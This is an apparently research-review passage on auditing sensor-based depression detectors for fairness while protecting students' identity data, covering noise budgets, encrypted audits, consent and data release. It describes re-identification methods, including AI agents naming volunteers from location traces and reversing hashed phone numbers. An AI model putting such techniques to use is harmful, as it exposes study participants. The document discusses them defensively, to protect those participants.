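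These ratings also showed the surprising preference for schemes that collected more data. Demographic data alone scored 67%, demographic data with hiring decisions 70%, and both with qualifications 75%. He and colleagues suggest that students wished to contribute more. Another possible explanation is that people who want software to reward merit may also want an audit to look at qualifications, since the most popular goal, at 79%, was to select the most qualified candidates. Neither explanation shows that students would welcome more questions about disability or immigration.

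### Adding noise to the published totals

Differential privacy limits what an audit's published results can reveal about any one person. A researcher adds random noise to each total, and the amount depends on the privacy budget, ε. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.65 for a budget of 0.5. A smaller budget gives stronger privacy but requires more noise.

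For a count, researchers often draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. Its standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 2.8 when ε is 0.5. With that ε, about one draw in 20 is above 6 or below −6, so a true count of 5 could easily appear as anything from −1 to 11.

Suppose a detector missed two of five depressed disabled students, a miss rate of 40%. If the noise adds 2.8 to the two missed cases and subtracts 2.8 from the three caught, the published counts become 4.8 and 0.2, and the miss rate becomes 96%. If the noise is reversed, the published count of missed students is negative.

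The same noise distorts the estimate for a larger group much less. With 53 depressed disabled students and a true miss rate of 50%, sampling error alone is about 6.9 percentage points. Adding the noise raises the total error to about 7.8 points, which many auditors would accept.

Auditing several attributes uses up the budget faster, because each additional table reveals more about the same people. If a researcher divides a total budget of 0.5 equally among five attributes, each gets 0.1 and the standard deviation of the noise rises to 14. Researchers studying 200 people could not usefully publish results for all five.

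Zaccour and colleagues tested this kind of noise in simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending in Georgia and the other predicting public health insurance coverage in New York. They concluded that a budget of 0.5 was enough for reliable results with 1,000 people, and that the budget could be as low as 0.05 with more than 5,000 people. Even 1,000 people is about five times the size of the largest GLOBEM sample.

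"Reliable" here means an auditor would rarely misread the result, but she could still get the size of the gap badly wrong. With 1,000 people and a budget of 0.5, when the true gap was large, only 8% of the noisy estimates in the insurance data and 41% in the reoffending data fell within the range from the full audit data. Much of that scatter probably comes from the smaller sample. The paper's figures for small gaps are identical at 1,000 and 5,000 people, which looks like a copying error, so I would not rely on them.

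The size of each group matters more than the total. About a fifth of the people in the insurance data belonged to the smaller racial group, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 200 of them. Zaccour and colleagues warn against very small budgets for unbalanced data and for combinations of attributes. Even without added noise, for a true gap of seven points in the reoffending data, the wrong group appeared worse off in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500.

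They also tested synthetic data, which software generates to resemble real records. Every generator they tried produced data that understated the disparities, and one made the groups look equal regardless of the real disparities. This is useful evidence for a company that has to show, under the AI Act, why synthetic data would not be enough.

Another limit of differential privacy is that, in its usual form, somebody holds the real answers and adds the noise before publication. If each answer were split between two organisations, they could calculate the totals and add the noise jointly, so nobody would see the individual answers or the exact totals. That would be a strong design for an audit with hundreds of people in each group.

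### How companies have done it

LinkedIn has combined most of these methods. Only about 6% of its American members have reported their race or ethnicity, and they chose to do so, which makes them a poor sample of the rest. In June 2026 Osoba and colleagues described how the company now audits its ranking systems without a database of members' races:

1. The responsible AI team estimates race probabilities from surnames and postcodes. It adds the self-reports after randomly changing 5.26% of them.
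2. That team and the product team encrypt members' account numbers with two keys. The result is the same whichever key comes first, so the teams can match records without reading the account numbers, which they then delete.
3. The product team encrypts the ranking system's results. The responsible AI team weights them by race probability and adds them up without being able to read them.
4. The responsible AI team multiplies each group's two totals by the same secret random number. The product team decrypts them and divides one by the other, which gives the group's average without revealing its size.

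The encryption worked well in a test on artificial data with known answers, giving results within 0.0003 of the truth. The random changes to self-reports correspond to a privacy budget of 4.5, which the paper describes as weak protection on its own. The system relies more on encryption, prompt deletion and limits on who may run which measurements.

The company found no statistically significant racial disparities in two ranking systems, but the audits' methods weaken this as evidence of fairness. One audit merged Black, Hispanic and Native American members into a single group, so it could have missed a problem that affected only one of them. The other kept six groups separate, but counted the system as showing low bias if the groups' confidence intervals overlapped. When two estimates are equally precise, the gap between them must be about 40% larger for their intervals not to overlap than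 to be significant in an ordinary test at the same level.

The intervals also leave out errors in the race estimates. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that members with vague estimates pull the measured gaps towards zero. In the audit with six groups, ranking quality for every group was below 80% of the figure for the full test data. They suspect this happened because they had to exclude members outside the United States and in some American states, so the result may not apply to all the system's users.

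Airbnb's Project Lighthouse measures whether hosts accept guests of different races equally often. Airbnb has an outside organisation estimate race and protects the data with k-anonymity, which makes each record indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others on selected details. Meta uses the surname-and-address method to measure how fairly it delivers advertisements. Outside organisations help with the calculation, and noise is added to the totals.

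A small research team could copy LinkedIn's division of duties, but probably not its software. Osoba and colleagues report that testing the two-party system cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable ordinary system. A team that asks participants their race can also leave out the race estimates, which are the least accurate part of the system and account for much of its complexity.

### Repairs can expose some groups more than others

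An audit that finds a gap often leads to a repair, and retraining a model can change how much it reveals about the people in its training data. In a membership inference attack, someone uses a model's predictions to guess whether a particular person's record was in that data. Models often make more confident predictions on records they were trained on. If a depression detector was trained only on one clinic's patients, a correct guess would reveal that the person had been a patient there.

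In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) tested five fairness repairs on ten versions of six public datasets and on one artificial dataset. They divided people by both a sensitive attribute and their true label, then measured how well attacks worked on each subgroup. The smallest subgroups were consistently the most exposed, with or without a repair. The paper's mathematical explanation is that one person's influence on what a model learns about their group is roughly inversely proportional to the group's size. By that rule, one of five disabled students has about ten times as much influence as one of 50, and is therefore more exposed to attacks.

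No repair reduced the risk in every case. Enforcing a fairness rule during training gave the largest reductions for random forests, which combine many decision trees, but worked poorly for single trees and neural networks. Giving some records more weight produced small improvements in the simpler models. Adjusting predictions after training made attacks little better than guessing, but shifted errors between groups unpredictably. The repairs changed overall accuracy by no more than about three percentage points, but changed accuracy for individual subgroups by as much as 33 points.

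Training a model with differential privacy made attacks much less successful but greatly reduced accuracy for some people. In one test on bank-marketing data, accuracy for customers with the favourable label fell by 43 percentage points in one age group and 55 in the other, to below 5% in both. Accuracy for customers with the opposite label rose slightly or moderately. This pattern occurs when a model gives nearly everyone the same prediction. Suleymanov and colleagues note that fairness scores often improved because the model had become similarly useless for both groups.

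After any repair, a developer should therefore measure attack success as well as error rates for each group. This may be impractical in a small sensing study, since the smallest dataset in these experiments had 1,000 records. It is safer to keep identity data out of training and restrict outsiders' access to the model. Training with differential privacy protects the people in the training data, but not those whose identity data the auditor holds separately.

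### Who has to be trusted, and who asks

Splitting answers between two organisations protects participants only if the organisations do not combine their parts. A university and a charity might keep their parts separate for years and then receive court orders from the same government. Choosing a partner in another country could make it harder for one government to obtain both parts, but the study would then fall under a second set of privacy laws. At LinkedIn, both teams work for the same company, so the separation depends on its internal rules.

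Participants also have to trust software that they can't inspect. A student answering a disability question may read that the app will split her answer, but she can't tell whether it also keeps a copy. Independent experts could check the code and publish their findings, which would give her a better reason to trust the app than a diagram of the encryption would.

Even if nobody can see individual answers, the university is still asking for them, and students who distrust it may refuse. Their refusals can bias the error rate even when it is calculated exactly. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Nobody can read free-text answers to code them or notice that someone misunderstood the question, so researchers have to settle the answer options and test them beforehand.

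### What small published totals reveal

A published total can disclose a person's answer even if the researchers calculated the total with flawless encryption and nobody ever saw the answer itself. Suppose they report that all three disabled participants in their study were depressed. Anyone who knows that a classmate with a visible disability took part now knows that she is depressed.

Comparing two releases can have the same effect. For example, a March report might count 12 disabled participants, five of them depressed. If one student withdraws and the April report counts 11, four of them depressed, a reader can infer that the student who left was depressed. LinkedIn guards against such comparisons with minimum group sizes and a ban on certain measurements.

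Minimum group sizes protect identities only if readers can't recover the missing number by subtraction. If researchers withhold the number of depressed students with disabilities but report 40 depressed students in all and 37 without disabilities, the hidden number is three. They would have to withhold one of the other two numbers too.

These protections conflict with the advice in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* to publish the size and raw gap of groups too small to judge. For a group of five, those figures can expose its members, and adding enough noise to protect them makes the figures meaningless. Researchers can still report that the detector is untested for that group without saying how many members took part or how many were depressed.

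## How should identity data be consented to, stored and released?

Withholding small totals does not protect participants if someone obtains the underlying records. Sensing studies commonly replace names with codes, but the routine recorded in a student's sensor data can still identify her. Researchers therefore have to protect the sensor data as well as the identity data, from the consent form to the public release.

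### Why removing names is not enough

Xu and colleagues tested how distinctive the routines in GLOBEM are. They treated each of the 705 person-years as a separate person, trained a simple classifier on some of each person's data, and had it match the remaining data to their owners. With one day of training data per person, it was right 7.7% of the time, compared with 0.14% for random guessing. Its accuracy rose to 26.2% with ten days of data and 46.3% with 50.

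The result does not mean that a stranger who downloads the file could name 46% of the participants, because the classifier was given labelled examples, from the same term, of everyone it had to recognise, and a stranger would have none. The four years of data also differ enough that, in another test, a classifier trained on 100 people identified the year of a record 91.1% of the time. Some of the success in identifying individuals therefore probably came from narrowing 705 candidates to the 137 to 218 from a single year.

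An attacker with outside data might do better than the classifier. Suppose a student's former partner still knows her Fitbit password and has approved access to GLOBEM. The partner could look up her step totals for a few consecutive days and search the released features for the same sequence. Xu and colleagues shifted the dates only by whole weeks, so the days are still in order. A match would reveal the student's depression scores.

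Phone use can also identify people. *Beyond Screen Time*, a 2026 study of app logs, tested whether people could be recognised from which apps they used, when, and in what order. The top match was correct for 15% to 22% of people, depending on the group. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy*, a 2025 review, reports that studies of wearable data matched records accurately from small fragments.

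A high matching rate can still exaggerate the harm. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) criticises an attack that reconstructed people's movements from aggregate counts. Most of the matches probably succeeded because home and work account for most of anyone's movements, so an attacker who already knew both places might have learned little. It is better to measure how much the attacker learns beyond what she already knew. By that measure the Fitbit example is serious, because an attacker can use step counts to learn someone's depression score.

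### From coordinates to a name

Raw location data make it much easier to identify a stranger. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone locations around their real home and work addresses. AI agents found each volunteer's home and workplace in the data, looked up the addresses, and searched public directories, employers' websites and social media for a matching person.

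The agents correctly named 18 of the 43 and wrongly named one. The researchers checked manually and found that only 25 of the 43 could be identified from public sources. Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average, so an attacker could try to identify all 200 participants in a campus study for about $450. Thees and colleagues describe a 2007 study in which a simpler automated method named about 5% of 172 drivers.

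Students in a large hall of residence would be harder to name than students who commute from their parents' homes, because the agents often stopped when many people shared an address. The attack also needs coordinates, which is another reason to convert locations into features before they leave the phone.

### Small cells

Identity data can single people out even when their routines are not distinctive, because some combinations of answers are shared by only a few participants (a "small cell"). Black students make up 3.3% of GLOBEM's records and disabled students 9.1%. If the two attributes were independent, a wave of 155 students would contain about 0.5 people who were both, so a record showing both would probably describe only one person. The 2018 wave, which had 155 students, included only five Black and five disabled students, which lowers the expected overlap to 0.16.

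Every extra question divides the participants into smaller groups. Three gender options, seven racial categories, and yes-or-no answers on disability, birth abroad and first-generation status produce 168 combinations. A study of 200 students would average just over one student per combination, and students with unusual answers are the most likely to be the only ones with their combination.

A unique record identifies someone only if the attacker knows that the person took part. On a campus, wearing a study wristband may reveal this. Xu and colleagues report one non-binary student in the 2020 wave. This count reveals little by itself, but if the data file had a gender column, anyone who knew that student had taken part could find the student's whole record.

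### What sensor data reveal about identity

Deleting the gender column from a dataset would not fully hide gender. In *You Are How You Walk*, Surma, Rahman and colleagues (2023) trained models to guess each person's gender, whether they were at least 55, and whether they had a high or medium level of education. The models used a week of step counts from 997 German adults aged 30 to 91, recorded every 15 seconds by a thigh sensor.

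Surma and colleagues scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing scores 0.50. The best models scored 0.78 for gender, 0.78 for age and 0.65 for education. The education result probably reflects age, because a model trained only to predict age scored 0.64 when they used it to predict education. The scores may be somewhat too high, because they tried a very large number of models on the same people before choosing the best.

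Other sensors give similar clues. *A-GE* (2026), a proposal for checking users' ages from phone motion, found that the motion data revealed users' gender much better than it revealed their handedness. Home location can reveal more. *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon* (2025) links phone users' home areas to census figures on poverty, education and ethnicity, though these figures describe neighbourhoods and may be wrong for any one resident. *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (2025) calls inferring such traits from behaviour "intrinsically difficult".

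None of these studies tested disability, immigration status or parents' education. A wheelchair user's step count may well stand out, so withholding identity data probably protects some attributes better than others.

### What participants should agree to

Participants can't weigh these risks if they don't know what their devices record. *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* (Nebeker, Murray and colleagues, 2017) drew on interviews with ten Latino women, a focus group of five Somali women and a survey of 39 Pacific Islanders. The Latino and Somali women were unfamiliar with the tracking devices. One interviewee said some people would see GPS as "a way to find them".

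Another person worried about undocumented people who travel with a participant. These samples are too small to show how common such fears are, but that worry has a sound technical basis. A participant's phone records the route of everyone in the car, and GLOBEM's app also logged nearby Bluetooth devices. A participant cannot consent for her passengers, so the team should collect less data about them.

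Breslin, Shareck and Fuller (2019), in *Research ethics for mobile sensing device use by vulnerable populations*, recommend showing participants each type of data and what someone could deduce from it. A consent page could map a fictional student's week twice, once with a pin on her home and once showing only her census tract. A survey of Americans' comfort with location data, *From "I have nothing to hide" to "It looks like stalking"* (2025), used similar maps.

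The form should then ask for four separate permissions:

1. to collect sensor data and depression scores;
2. to use identity answers in a fairness audit;
3. to combine those answers with data from named partner universities;
4. to let outside researchers use the sensor features.

Only the first request should be a condition of taking part, and refusing the others should not affect payment. The second request could read: "We want to check whether the model makes more mistakes for some groups of students. May we use your answers on the next page for this?"

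The team should ask the identity questions at enrolment so it can see which groups later drop out. These questions should come after the first depression questionnaire so they don't influence its answers. Every question needs a "prefer not to answer" option, which the software should store separately from a blank.

The form should also explain what the team will do if police or immigration officers demand the data. Breslin and colleagues warn that following earlier advice to hand data over when a legal writ requires it could endanger undocumented migrants. They point to Canadian guidance under which protecting confidentiality may mean opposing a demand in court. An American team with a Certificate of Confidentiality can promise more protection, but the form should say that the certificate does not bind the watch's manufacturer.

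A participant who consents in the first week may think differently by the fifth. Breslin and colleagues describe a renewal process in which participants see maps of their own data before deciding whether to continue. They also want participants to be able to pause recording, and mention an app that let users delete data from a chosen period. However, a gap that recurs at the same time every week can still be revealing.

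### Where to keep the answers

Bogen lists pseudonyms, access controls, encryption, retention limits and separate teams among the safeguards for identity data. A small study can combine most of them by keeping three files under different codes:

| File | Contents | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Names, emails, payments | Study coordinator |
| Sensor | Features and depression scores | Modelling team |
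| Identity | Answers about group membership | A data steward outside the team |

To run the audit, the modelling team sends the steward a list with an audit code, the true label and the model's prediction for each student. The steward matches the codes to the identity answers and returns totals. This keeps the identity answers from the modelling team and keeps where students sleep from the steward. The table that connects the codes needs a separate key, which the coordinator can hold.

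An access log should record who opened each file, when and why, but not participants' answers. Someone outside the project should review the log. It cannot stop an authorised person from copying a file, but it makes the copying easier to trace.

The team should set deletion dates for the data and its backups before collecting anything. Funders and universities often require researchers to keep data for several years so that others can check the results. The team can usually meet that need by keeping the analysis code, the error totals and the sensor features. It should ask the ethics board for permission to delete the identity file earlier.

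### Withdrawal and results

Deleting the code table protects participants, but it also prevents the team from finding a student's record if she later asks to withdraw. Participants therefore need to know the last date they can remove their answers. They should be able to withdraw their identity answers without leaving the study.

The deadline for withdrawing data should fall before the team publishes totals or releases data, because nobody can reliably take back a file that other researchers have downloaded. Publishing only once also prevents anyone from comparing totals from before and after a withdrawal.

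Participants should receive a plain summary of the audit, including the groups for which it was inconclusive. At enrolment, the team should tell them whether anyone will respond to a worrying depression score. Breslin and colleagues advise against active monitoring but recommend giving everyone contact details for support services. That may not be enough in a depression study, because the questionnaire can ask about suicidal thoughts. The ethics board should approve a plan for responding to those answers before the first student completes the questionnaire.

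### How to release the data

GLOBEM's release is a sensible compromise. Its files contain daily features and survey scores, but no coordinates or identity data. To get access, researchers must complete ethics training, obtain approval from PhysioNet, which hosts health research data, and sign an agreement. The agreement forbids them to share access or try to identify anyone, and requires them to report anything that might reveal an identity. The dataset's supplement also bans commercial use and sharing copies, even with another department of the same university. Anyone who wants the demographic file must send Xu and colleagues a research plan.

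These rules rely on users keeping their promises after downloading the files. The survey scores also contain clues about identity. They include a scale of 33 physical symptoms, apparently the one the campus project used to help decide who counted as disabled. A very high score may indicate a disability without proving it, so a team that withholds a disability column should check what the remaining columns reveal.

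Another dataset on PhysioNet, *BIG IDEAs Lab Glycemic Variability and Wearable Device Data 1.1.0*, includes a downloadable demographics file. This makes independent audits easier but also lets users link identity data to sensor data.

*EmoPhone* (2026), a dataset for studying emotions, keeps more detail than GLOBEM but disguises it. Its creators shifted each participant's longitude by a constant amount and replaced contacts' phone numbers with codes from a standard formula called MD5. Both disguises look weak. The latitude is still correct, so an attacker could shift the location trace east or west until its turns fit a street map. Possible phone numbers are also few enough that an attacker could run them all through the formula and look for matches, unless the creators added a secret value first. The documentation nevertheless states that nobody can recover the original digits.

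Some teams release synthetic records instead. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) proposes synthetic data with differential privacy for the public release of behavioural health data. Such data can help outsiders write and test software, but they are a poor basis for a fairness audit because every generator Zaccour and colleagues tried understated the disparities.

In the most protective arrangement, outsiders send their analysis to a server that the host controls and receive only totals that the host has checked. The All of Us programme has a similar system, in which researchers analyse participants' records on its cloud platform but may not download them or publish counts from 1 to 20. That limit suits a programme with hundreds of thousands of participants, but it would block most results from a study of 200.

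| Release | Can outsiders audit by identity? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Download that includes identity data | Yes | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Disguised raw data | Only if identity data are included | An attacker may undo the disguise |
| Features for approved users, identity data on request | After approval | Relies on users' promises |
| Synthetic records | Poorly | Understates gaps |
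| Analysis on the host's server | Yes | The host has to keep the identity data and check every result |

The team running a small study should remove identity data from the features it releases to approved users, and run audits for outsiders on its own server until it deletes the identity data. This limits independent checking, because nobody can repeat an audit after the deletion. The team can reduce that problem by inviting an outside auditor before then.

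### What a consent-led photograph dataset can teach

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in 2025, shows that a company can build an evaluation dataset with consent. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Sony paid the participants, had them describe their own identities, and let them withdraw later. The terms of use largely limit the dataset to measuring and reducing bias.

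Sensing researchers can copy the payment, the self-description, the right to withdraw and the limits on use, but the form of consent is harder to copy. People can see what a photograph shows before they agree to share it, whereas a student can't tell by looking at ten weeks of movement data that they reveal a clinic visit, or that next year's software will infer something new from them.

FHIBE's participants also agreed to let strangers see their faces, whereas a depression study promises confidentiality. An editor can find and remove a bystander in a photograph, but can't tell from a location trace that a passenger was there. FHIBE recruited people from all over the world, while participants in a campus study may live or work near someone who wants to read their records.

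### A plan for 200 students

Suppose an American university wants to test a depression detector on 200 students. The table gives the chance of finding a gap between miss rates of 50% and 30%, assuming 40% of students are depressed and 40% are first-generation. The other shares come from GLOBEM.

| Comparison | 200 students | 600 students on three campuses |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 45% | 89% |
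| First-generation and other students | 44% | 88% |
| Asian and White students | 39% | 83% |
| Born abroad and born in the country | 35% | 77% |
| Disabled and other students | 18% | 43% |

On its own, the university has less than a 50% chance of detecting any of these gaps. It should therefore agree with two similar campuses to use the same questions, devices and depression scale. If it can't reach that agreement, it should collect identity data only on an anonymous form, to describe its sample. The plan below assumes that the campuses agree.

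| Attribute | Ask? | Form | Who holds the answer | What the team publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Yes | Current gender, including non-binary | Data steward | Error rates for women and men |
| Race | Yes | Detailed checkboxes | Data steward | Error rates for Asian and White students |
| First-generation status | Yes | Each parent's highest education | Data steward | Error rates under one definition chosen in advance |
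| Immigrant background | Yes | Student born abroad, yes or no; no country | Split between the steward and a non-profit | Error rates for students born abroad and others |
| Legal immigration status | No | None | Nobody | A statement that the audit did not test it |
| Disability | Only anonymously | Six Washington Group questions, on a form without a code | Data steward | A rounded share of the sample, and interview findings |

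First-generation status should be the main comparison, because these students are less likely to seek care if the detector misses them. The team should register that choice and label the other three comparisons exploratory. Testing all four equally with a Bonferroni correction would lower the chances of detecting these gaps to about 58–75%.

The gender question leaves out sex assigned at birth because the detector uses movement and phone habits rather than a physical trait linked to sex. The race question will record a few students from groups too small to audit, and the team should list those groups as untested.

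Whether to ask about birthplace is the hardest decision. Birthplace could explain several kinds of error, and three campuses have nearly enough students to test this. But a list of students born abroad would interest immigration officers, so the plan splits each answer. If the non-profit pulls out, the team should drop the question. Asking about legal status would be far more dangerous and would cover about 12 students across all three campuses.

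Disability fails the sample-size test even with partners, because three campuses would provide only about 55 disabled students, perhaps 22 of them depressed. Linked questions about disability would become reasonable if the campuses committed to three years of recruitment, which could bring in 1,800 students, provided few took part twice. Until then, the team can pay disabled students for interviews about how the devices misread them. It should also let any participant mark a reading as unreliable, and store "ignore step count" rather than "uses a wheelchair".

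The phones should convert locations into features and never upload coordinates. Recording lasts ten weeks, and students have four more weeks to withdraw. The steward then calculates the totals once and publishes a group's error rates only if the system missed at least ten of the group's depressed students and detected at least ten others. No tables combine attributes. Within a year of publication, the steward and the non-profit delete the identity answers, and the coordinator deletes the table linking the codes.
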